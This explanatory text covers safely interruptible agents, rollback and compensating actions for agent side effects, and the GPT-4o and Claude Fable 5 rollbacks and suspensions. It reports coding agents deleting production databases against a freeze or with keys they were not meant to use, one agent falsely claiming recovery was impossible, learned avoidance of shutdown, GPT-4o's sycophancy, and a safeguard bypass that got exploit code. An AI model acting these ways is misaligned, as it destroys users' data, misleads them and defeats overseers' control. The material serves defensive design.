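An agent that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. The average reward for carrying falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended to discourage outdoor work. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do so by the same process.

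Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if this bias disappears over time, so that the agent eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. If the agent's own policy is π, the policy it actually follows is

INT(π) = θI·π_INT + (1 − θI)·π

Here, I is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect, and π_INT is the policy the operator imposes, such as standing still.

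#### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for learning the value of an action. Both add the immediate reward to a discounted value for whatever comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the next action the agent *actually takes*

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Orseau and Armstrong's smallest example sets it at one half and has two locations. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second. There it can earn another 1, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0.

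Without interruptions, always earning 1 is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, while staying put is worth 1.8, so the agent should move. If someone interrupts it in the second location at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, and an agent that takes the interruptions into account does better by staying where nobody interrupts it.

Suppose the agent's value estimates start out correct. In the second location, its own best action is worth 2. The forced action is worth 1, because it earns 0 immediately and leads to a future worth 2, discounted by half. After an interruption, Q-learning still values the move at 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best action available. Sarsa values the move at 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, because it uses the value of the forced action. If interruptions occur on half the visits, Sarsa's estimates average 1.75 at first, which is already too low, and the agent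 learns to stay put.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has forced a different action, so it learns the same values as it would without interruptions.

#### The limits of the theorem

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. If an operator always interrupted the agent at the same point, it would never learn what happens after that point, so θ has to start below 1 and rise toward it. In one version of the proof, the button can fail with probability 1/√n on the agent's nth visit to a situation, which is 10 percent on the hundredth visit and 1 percent on the ten-thousandth. A different constant can make failures rarer, but not impossible. An emergency stop designed to fail occasionally would violate the machinery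 standard's rule that it must override everything else. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster.

The result for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa in "Safely Interruptible Agents" also assumes a finite environment in which the agent can always return to any situation. This assumption excludes permanent harm, and preventing such harm is the main reason to want an off switch. The paper proves a weaker result for an idealized agent in a much larger class of environments, but no real computer could run that agent.

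The theorem largely doesn't cover language-model agents. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. A deployed model also usually doesn't update its weights during a run, so any resistance to shutdown needn't come from past interruptions. The model may read that a shutdown is coming, infer that this would prevent it from finishing its task, and resist the first time this happens.

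*Dynamic safe interruptibility for decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning* points out that agents in a team can learn from one another's interruptions as well as their own, and that the original definition of safe interruptibility doesn't extend naturally to this case. It proposes an alternative definition for agents that learn separately.

Safe interruptibility also does nothing to produce a good end state. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to keep its records ready for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong recognize this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown. They want the agent to both accept the shutdown and prepare its current tasks for it, which they say may require a completely different solution. For the refund agent, the harness can handle much of this preparation by blocking any payment that can't be finished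 and recorded before the scheduled stop.

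## Undoing what an agent has done: deleted data and compensating actions

A controlled stop does not undo damage the agent has already done. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

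Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes to the software and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could still reach the live data because Replit used one database for both testing and the published app. When some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It then wrote that rollback was impossible and that it had "destroyed all database versions".

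Neither claim was true. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr recovered its data, but says the agent's false answer nearly prevented this. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it was probably guessing. Anyone dealing with such an incident should look for the backups directly, or ask the company that stores them.

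Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced several changes. The agent now works only on a development database by default, and Replit's documentation says each published app gets a separate production database. Replit also added a one-click restore, gave the agent access to the documentation, and began building a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change, because it prevents this kind of loss, while a better restore only helps afterward.

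### A deletion that took the backups with it

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes a worse case from April 24, 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using a key from an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

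Railway kept each volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion removed them too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails, while people arrived to collect cars that the system had no record of. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

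Tom's Hardware reports that Railway eventually restored the data on April 27, apparently in full. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

Customers can't count on such a rescue. Another customer had lost a Railway volume through the same kind of request on April 13. A Railway employee told them in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

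Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Railway (2026) has since applied the same delay to that interface and now delays the deletion of backups as well. This moves the commit point from the moment of the request to two days later. The delay would have saved PocketOS, whose founder noticed the deletion within minutes, but it wouldn't help a company that discovered a missing archive the following week.

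### Three groups of side effects

Some side effects are erasable, meaning that someone can restore everything to its earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. A private file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, usually meets all three.

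Other side effects can only be compensated for. Once the shop has captured a payment, the charge stays in the bank's records, but the shop can offset it with a refund. Compensation may leave some harm behind. If the wrong charge caused a customer's rent payment to bounce, the refund doesn't reverse that.

A disclosed secret belongs to neither group. If the agent e-mails one customer's address to another, deleting the message from the shop's server doesn't change what the recipient knows. The shop can limit later harm from a leaked password by issuing a new one, but it can't replace a customer's address.

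Which group an action belongs to depends partly on the circumstances. An edit to a private price list is erasable, but once the shop publishes the list and customers order from it, restoring the file no longer undoes the effect. This makes it hard to sort tools in advance. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. They put 333 at the lowest level, which includes read-only tools, and 115 of the other 203 at the highest, which covers disclosures.

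These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance, and they may be too optimistic. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 of the original ratings and gave 67 tools a higher rating. Many of the disagreements arose from assumptions, such as whether an incidental notification counts as disclosure.

Tallam similarly divides actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable ones, and would require a rule that explicitly authorizes any non-compensable action.

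### How the mechanisms work

#### Before the action

A **dry run** shows what an action would change without performing it. Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, has a command for this. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes letting a Claude Code agent run that command and then apply the result. His new computer lacked the file in which Terraform records what it has built, so Terraform started creating infrastructure that already existed. Grigorev became suspicious only when he saw a long list of new resources. He cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He later let the agent run a command to destroy them without reviewing what it would delete. By then the agent had loaded the old record file, so the command destroyed the production system.

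A **staged write** puts a change in a holding area, where a person can review it and then apply or discard it. Railway stages changes to a project until the user deploys them. This didn't protect PocketOS because the agent sent its request to an older interface that bypassed the staging area. Like any other control, a staging area needs complete mediation, meaning that every change must go through it.

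A **checkpoint** is a saved state that engineers can return to. For an agent in a sandbox, it needs to include both the memory of the running programs and the file system. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, saves both. Restoring only the files could leave a running program with data in memory that refers to files that no longer exist.

The agent has to wait while the software saves a checkpoint. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured about 0.84 seconds for one existing agent sandbox and 1.07 seconds for another, so an agent that saved before each of 100 actions would wait about a minute and a half in total. Restoring took 0.64 and 0.42 seconds. A method that copies only the files and repeats the agent's earlier actions needed 14.2 seconds to restore. Incremental checkpoints shorten the wait by saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint.

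#### During and after the action

A **transaction log** records actions as the agent takes them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds one to existing agent frameworks. Before a tool runs, RAC records the tool, its inputs and the status "pending". Afterward it adds the result and changes the status to "completed" or "failed". If the program crashes in between, engineers can see from the pending entry which action to check.

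Databases keep a similar log of every change. According to Railway's documentation, archiving this log lets a customer restore a database to any moment in the archived period, such as the second before the deletion, instead of to the previous night's backup. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, also recommends linking each side effect to the records that justified it. If the shop discovered that a list of returned goods was faulty, it could then find every refund that relied on it.

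**Compensating actions** use the log to repair what a checkpoint can't reach. RAC pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". It looks for these pairs first in the tool's own description, then in definitions from the application's developer, and asks a language model only if both are missing. When a tool fails, RAC proceeds as follows:

1. It tries again, if the fault looks temporary.
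2. It looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If neither works, it reads the log and puts the actions in reverse order, so that it undoes each action before the ones it depended on.
4. For each action, it finds the paired tool, takes the inputs it needs from the log (such as the flight's confirmation number), and runs it.
5. It reports what happened to the agent, which can then make a new plan.

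Database researchers proposed this approach in 1987 under the name *saga*, which splits a long transaction into a series of short ones, each with a compensating step. Agents complicate it because nobody knows in advance which steps they will take. The earlier SagaLLM system has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the workflow. Perera and colleagues object that the model may choose the wrong step or the wrong inputs. *POLAR* (2026) instead uses a structured description of the tools to work out a recovery sequence before the action happens. Before approving a refund, a clerk could then see how the shop would reverse it.

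### A rollback with three actions

Tallam defines rollback in terms of three inputs. One is the run's current state, σ. Another is the checkpoint to return to, σ₀. The third is C, a list of the side effects between them. Rollback restores σ₀ after running C⁻¹, the inverse actions, "if available". If the agent has taken actions o₁, o₂ and o₃, then running the inverses in reverse order gives

C⁻¹ = o₃⁻¹, then o₂⁻¹, then o₁⁻¹

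Suppose the online shop also has a sales agent. It reserves the last lamp in stock for a customer, charges her $50, and sends an email promising delivery on Thursday. It then tries to book a courier, but no courier serves her address, so the harness rolls back the order.

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Send the e-mail (o₃) | None; the shop can only send a correction | Two e-mails, and anything the customer did after reading the first |
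| Charge $50 (o₂) | Refund $50 | A charge and a refund on her statement, and any fee the payment provider keeps |
| Reserve the lamp (o₁) | Release the lamp | Nothing, unless someone else found it out of stock and went elsewhere |

The run's own state is back at σ₀, but the customer may already have taken Thursday off work. The order of the steps also matters. If the harness released the lamp first and the refund then failed, another customer could buy the lamp before the first got their money back.

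If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, a simplification that Perera and colleagues acknowledge. It would therefore skip the e-mail, and its report could imply that the rollback was complete. Listing the e-mail as something a person still has to deal with would be a safer default. RAC's published algorithm also stops when a compensating action fails. If the refund failed, the lamp would stay reserved until someone intervened, which in this case is better than selling it.

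The shop could avoid most of the residue by reordering the original actions. The agent could reserve the lamp, place a hold on $50 without collecting it, book the courier, collect the money, and only then send the e-mail. When the courier booking failed, the harness would only have to release the hold and the lamp. In general, actions that can't be undone should come after the steps most likely to fail.

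### What experiments have found

Few researchers have studied rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. None of them tested whether an agent could undo the effects of its tools after its permission to use them had expired. The shop could easily face this problem if the refund agent's keys expired before anyone noticed a mistake.

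Perera and colleagues tested RAC on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and on REALM-Bench, a set of planning and scheduling problems. They made tools fail, and the task description did not warn the agent. An agent could still solve every REALM-Bench problem if it kept trying, so they added unsolvable ones, where the right outcome is to undo everything and stop. On complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery run by a language model, both in time and in the amount of text the model had to process. They say this is mainly because systems like SagaLLM can get stuck making new plans when something unexpected goes wrong. The comparison measures only efficiency, and three of the four authors work for WSO2, a software company, so an independent test of how completely RAC repairs side effects would be useful.

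Waghmare and Sufi ran smaller experiments on the quality of the recovery itself. One involved text files that an agent had edited. They compared three ways of restoring a file, in 48 trials:

- Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, but it erased anything a colleague had written since.
- Restoring only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit protected the colleague's work by leaving the agent's edit in place.
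- Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, provided they were in separate paragraphs. If the edits overlapped, the software left the decision to a person.

They found the same conflict in a database. If an agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database to its original state but also destroys the colleague's row. A check that only compared the database before the agent acted with the database after the deletion would report a perfect recovery.

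Another test used Git, the most common version-control program. The authors had rated a commit as fully restorable because Git's documented way of undoing one seemed safe. But when the user was in the middle of merging two versions of a project, the procedure didn't bring back Git's record of the unfinished merge. These tests used simple local files and one change at a time, so they can show that a recovery method fails in some cases but not how often it would fail in a real company.

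Reliable undo might also reduce the number of approvals an agent needs, since people needn't check changes that can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi tested this idea on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, asking for approval before every change would have produced 1,895 requests. Their own system, which considers reversibility and also watches for data leaving the company, would have produced 1,904.

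Saving a copy of files before private edits would have removed only 15 requests, one from an ordinary run and 14 from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions. Undo would therefore have saved honest users almost no work on these tasks. It might save more for users of a coding agent, which spends most of its time editing files, but the benchmarks consist largely of office, travel and customer-service tasks.

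#### Letting the agent roll itself back

Some researchers give the agent its own rollback tool. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can ask to return to an earlier state if it is repeating itself or has relied on a false assumption. The tool accepts only a reason and can't change the environment directly, so the agent never controls the saved states. The agent returns to the earlier state with a note on what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent and its environment together and keeps information from the failed attempt.

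The note matters because a full rollback also erases the agent's memory of its mistake. Replit's guide, for example, described a rollback that covered the conversation with the agent as well as the database. An agent restored that way could delete the same data again for the same reason. The shop should also keep its logs outside the area it rolls back, or the rollback may erase the evidence of what went wrong.

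An agent's own rollback tool is useful when a coding approach isn't working, but it's a poor safeguard against serious errors because the agent has to recognize the error first. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse.

### Where rollback fails

Restoring the shop's own records doesn't change the records other companies hold. When Crane restored his three-month-old backup, some newer customers no longer existed in his database, but the payment company Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them. He expected sorting this out to take weeks. The restore was still worthwhile because his customers needed a working system.

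Similar problems can arise when several agents work on the same records. If one agent wrongly adds 20 lamps to the stock count and another sells five of them, resetting the count doesn't cancel the five orders. Tallam recommends that the software check for conflicts, meaning later changes to the same data, before it undoes anything. This detects the five orders, but a person or another rule still has to decide what to do about them.

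A restored agent may also regain permissions it has already used. Suppose a clerk gives the agent a single-use approval for a $900 refund, and the agent uses it. If engineers then restore a checkpoint from before the refund, the approval looks unused, and the agent could send the money again. (Resuming a paused run caused similar repeats in Khan's framework tests.) *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prototype, ACRFence, that guards against this by logging irreversible effects and checking the log after a restore. ACRFence works only if someone has correctly identified which effects are irreversible. *Planarian*, which runs compensating actions for remote changes, needs those actions to exist and succeed.

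Even a successful restore can destroy good work. The rollback in Replit's guide discarded every change after the checkpoint, including the user's own. Current designs discard less. When someone restores a production backup, Replit keeps the data it replaces, although only Replit's support staff can help recover it. Railway keeps the old volume but removes any backups newer than the one restored. In both cases, the safest first step is to save a separate copy of the damaged database, because it may contain the only record of what customers did after the backup.

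None of these methods works if the agent can destroy the saved copies. Grigorev's database held two and a half years of students' coursework, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, and the agent's command deleted both the database and its automatic backups. To get a quick response that night, he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his cloud bill. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

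He now keeps backups outside the resources that Terraform manages, so a command to destroy all those resources no longer deletes the backups. He also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that someone with the right access can turn it off. An agent with that access could presumably do the same, so the backups should require a key that the agent never holds.

Grigorev had also never fully tested whether his backups worked. A program now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It then stops the copy but keeps it until the next night as a ready replacement. This check would reveal a missing or unusable backup before he needed it, though a single query can't confirm that every record is intact. His agents can no longer run Terraform commands, and he carries out every deletion himself.

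## Suspending or rolling back a deployed model: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

If the fault is in the model, restoring the shop's records helps only briefly, because the agent will keep making the same mistakes. The shop rents the model and can't repair it, but the developer can return customers to an earlier version or withdraw the model until it has a fix. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order.

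### How a developer changes the model that users reach

When the refund agent sends a complaint to the developer's servers, the request includes the name of a model. A routing program looks up which stored version that name refers to and sends the request to machines running it. Some names always refer to one dated version, while others, such as the default in a chat app, refer to whichever version the developer currently prefers. To roll back, the developer changes the name to refer to the older version, and later requests go to that version without the customer having to do anything.

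Changing the entry may take seconds, but the old version also has to be running on enough machines. A large model takes time to load, and the new version may be using the hardware. Developers therefore tend to move traffic in steps, checking for errors before each increase.

Developers often release a new version to a small share of users first. If a developer handles a million conversations a day and sends 1 percent of them to the new version, a fault that appears in one conversation in 1,000 will affect about 10 conversations a day instead of 1,000. But the developer will notice the fault only if it affects something the developer measures. Customers complain when they don't get their refunds, for example, but they may click the thumbs-up when a model gives them undeserved praise.

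The routing program can also restrict a model without withdrawing it. It can admit only listed accounts or refuse requests from certain regions, though a network address doesn't reliably show where a user is. To restrict a capability, the developer can use a classifier that inspects each request and blocks it or sends it to a weaker model. All these restrictions depend on what the developer knows when the request arrives, which usually includes the account but may not include the user's nationality.

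To return to an old version, the developer must have kept its weights, the matching software, the classifiers and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The old version must also be able to read conversations and records created under the new one. If the shop rewrote its refund instructions to suit the new model, it should have kept the earlier wording too. Before lifting a suspension, the developer needs all of this plus its customers' accounts, settings and permissions.

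### GPT-4o: an update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it favored pleasing users over giving honest or sensible answers. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

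Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Training then makes flattery more likely, although neither answer's scores on the two signals have changed.

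OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

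The testers' warning was vague, so OpenAI would have had trouble deciding what to fix. But delaying a personality update does little harm, and the company could have asked the testers to investigate further. The user test was also weak evidence against the testers' concern, because people tend to like flattery.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paid users would follow, in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The prompt change was useful because it gave users some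 protection during the slower rollback.

The rollback couldn't withdraw advice people had already received. Someone who had quit a job or sent an angry message with ChatGPT's encouragement still faced the consequences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a small rate of bad advice could have affected many people. OpenAI's longer account doesn't estimate how many people acted on such advice. Any memories ChatGPT saved from conversations with the withdrawn version presumably remained, and OpenAI had found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

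Telling users what had happened was probably the closest thing to a compensating action, since it gave them a reason to reconsider the advice. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, add tests for sycophancy, and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

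### Knight Capital: when the old version is the dangerous one

OpenAI was returning to a version that had served the same users a few days earlier. The American brokerage Knight Capital did not have that advantage on August 1, 2012, when it removed new code from its trading system and made a fault much worse. The system did not involve AI, but developers who route requests between versions of a model face a similar risk. A 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened.

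Knight's system, which ran on eight servers, split customers' large orders into small ones and sent those to the market. In late July, Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a marker inside an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

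A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal that the large ones were complete.

Knight's staff reasonably suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving over 397 million shares, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

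The old code had been harmless only while no orders carried the flag. To roll back safely, Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders first, or disconnect the system from the market while staff compared the eight servers. Knight had also missed a chance to act before trading began, when the system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

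The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a new version of its payment program expects amounts in cents, and the shop changes the agent's instructions to match. If an engineer then restores the old program, which expects dollars, a $40 refund becomes a $4,000 one. The engineer has to restore the instructions and the program together, on every machine, and test one refund before letting the rest through.

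### Claude Fable 5: a suspension by export control

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general users, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

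At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by NewsTimes, the company had to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and violations carried civil and criminal penalties.

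| Date (2026) | What changed | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | General users | Selected partners |
| June 12 | First Commerce Department letter | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Second letter | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| June 30 to July 1 | End of the controls, then restored access | Users worldwide | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

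The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, but not Americans. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

#### The legal basis

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company that a particular export needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it. The order applied to every foreign person in the world, and Mayer Brown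 knows of no precedent for using these grounds that broadly.

It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code. Companies had also relied on three opinions the department published, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, when they treated remote access to software as something other than an export.

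The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules don't treat releasing a compiled program to a foreigner as a deemed export even though someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) offers the more promising theory that an answer useful for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

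No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

#### What customers did in the meantime

Customers could switch to another of Anthropic's models or to a competitor's, but little public evidence shows how many did or how well it worked. Their protests are better documented. In a complaint quoted in TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company can't regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals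 signed an open letter dated June 14 asking the government to lift the controls.

A business that relied on Fable 5 had no warning and no date for the model's return. If the refund agent had used it, the shop would have had to choose and test another model that weekend, or send the complaints to clerks.

#### How access returned

The second letter, on June 26, let organizations identified in an annex use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the trusted partners and of Anthropic. This restricted access by account, which Anthropic could enforce because it knew which organizations its customers belonged to.

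The department withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the restored service was slightly more restricted than before.

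Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The department didn't explain which of these steps was decisive, so another developer in the same position couldn't be sure what would be enough.

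### Whether the suspension was justified

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented the order as a last resort. In a statement reported by Tom's Hardware, he said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. An unnamed senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Rozenshtein notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the warning is hard to dismiss as an enemy's attack.

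Safeguards were also the only thing keeping Fable 5's users from using Mythos 5's abilities. Officials who had seen one bypass couldn't know that evening how much more it might give access to. That is a fairly good argument for a short suspension while experts tested the technique, but a weaker argument for an 18-day suspension.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that if such evidence were generally enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, essentially all new releases would halt. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it had tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, suspending Fable 5 barely limited what attackers could do. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access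 to those models and the Amazon report could check it. The company also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the change.

CEPA points out that the suspension also affected people using the models to defend computer systems. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so the government had less reason to cut off Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

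Some critics suspected a political motive. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and said he couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness (Fortune, 2026). The administration was already in a dispute with the company and reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. This is consistent with a grudge but doesn't prove one, since officials had a specific report about Fable 5.

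Others objected to the procedure. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the White House bypassed a voluntary review process it had chosen ten days earlier. Four House members from both parties asked in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and whether unrestricted models had similar abilities.

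Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision at a hearing in July. He told lawmakers that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and hadn't required a review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He compared the letter with an ordinary license application. His defense doesn't fully answer the House members, who had asked about a separate interagency process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

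Sacks and Anthropic agree on more than their language suggests. Sacks wanted the bypass fixed, and Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process. The main factual dispute is whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request before the letter arrived, and outsiders can't settle it without records of what was said. The new classifier took time to train, but Fable 5 could already send some risky requests to an older model. Anthropic could probably have temporarily sent all cybersecurity requests to that model much sooner, which would have left most customers with a working service.

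### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because every request passed through servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A developer doesn't control copies that other people run from published weights, so it can't change their system prompts or redirect their users to an older version. Marketing AI Institute reports that Paul Roetzer said OpenAI couldn't have rolled back the GPT-4o update if the model had been open.

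Anthropic's repair wouldn't have worked on released copies either. Its new classifier runs alongside the model, so someone with the weights can leave it out. Safeguards trained into the weights are included in each copy, but the owner can weaken them with further training.

Some restrictions are still possible after release. The developer can take down its download page and ask hosting platforms to do the same, which makes new copies harder to find. Companies that run the model for paying customers can suspend it or add classifiers, and many users rely on them because large models need expensive hardware. The developer can forbid certain uses in its license, though that mainly deters businesses worth suing. It can also publish a safer version and hope people switch. These steps reduce casual misuse, but a determined attacker with a saved copy can ignore all of them.

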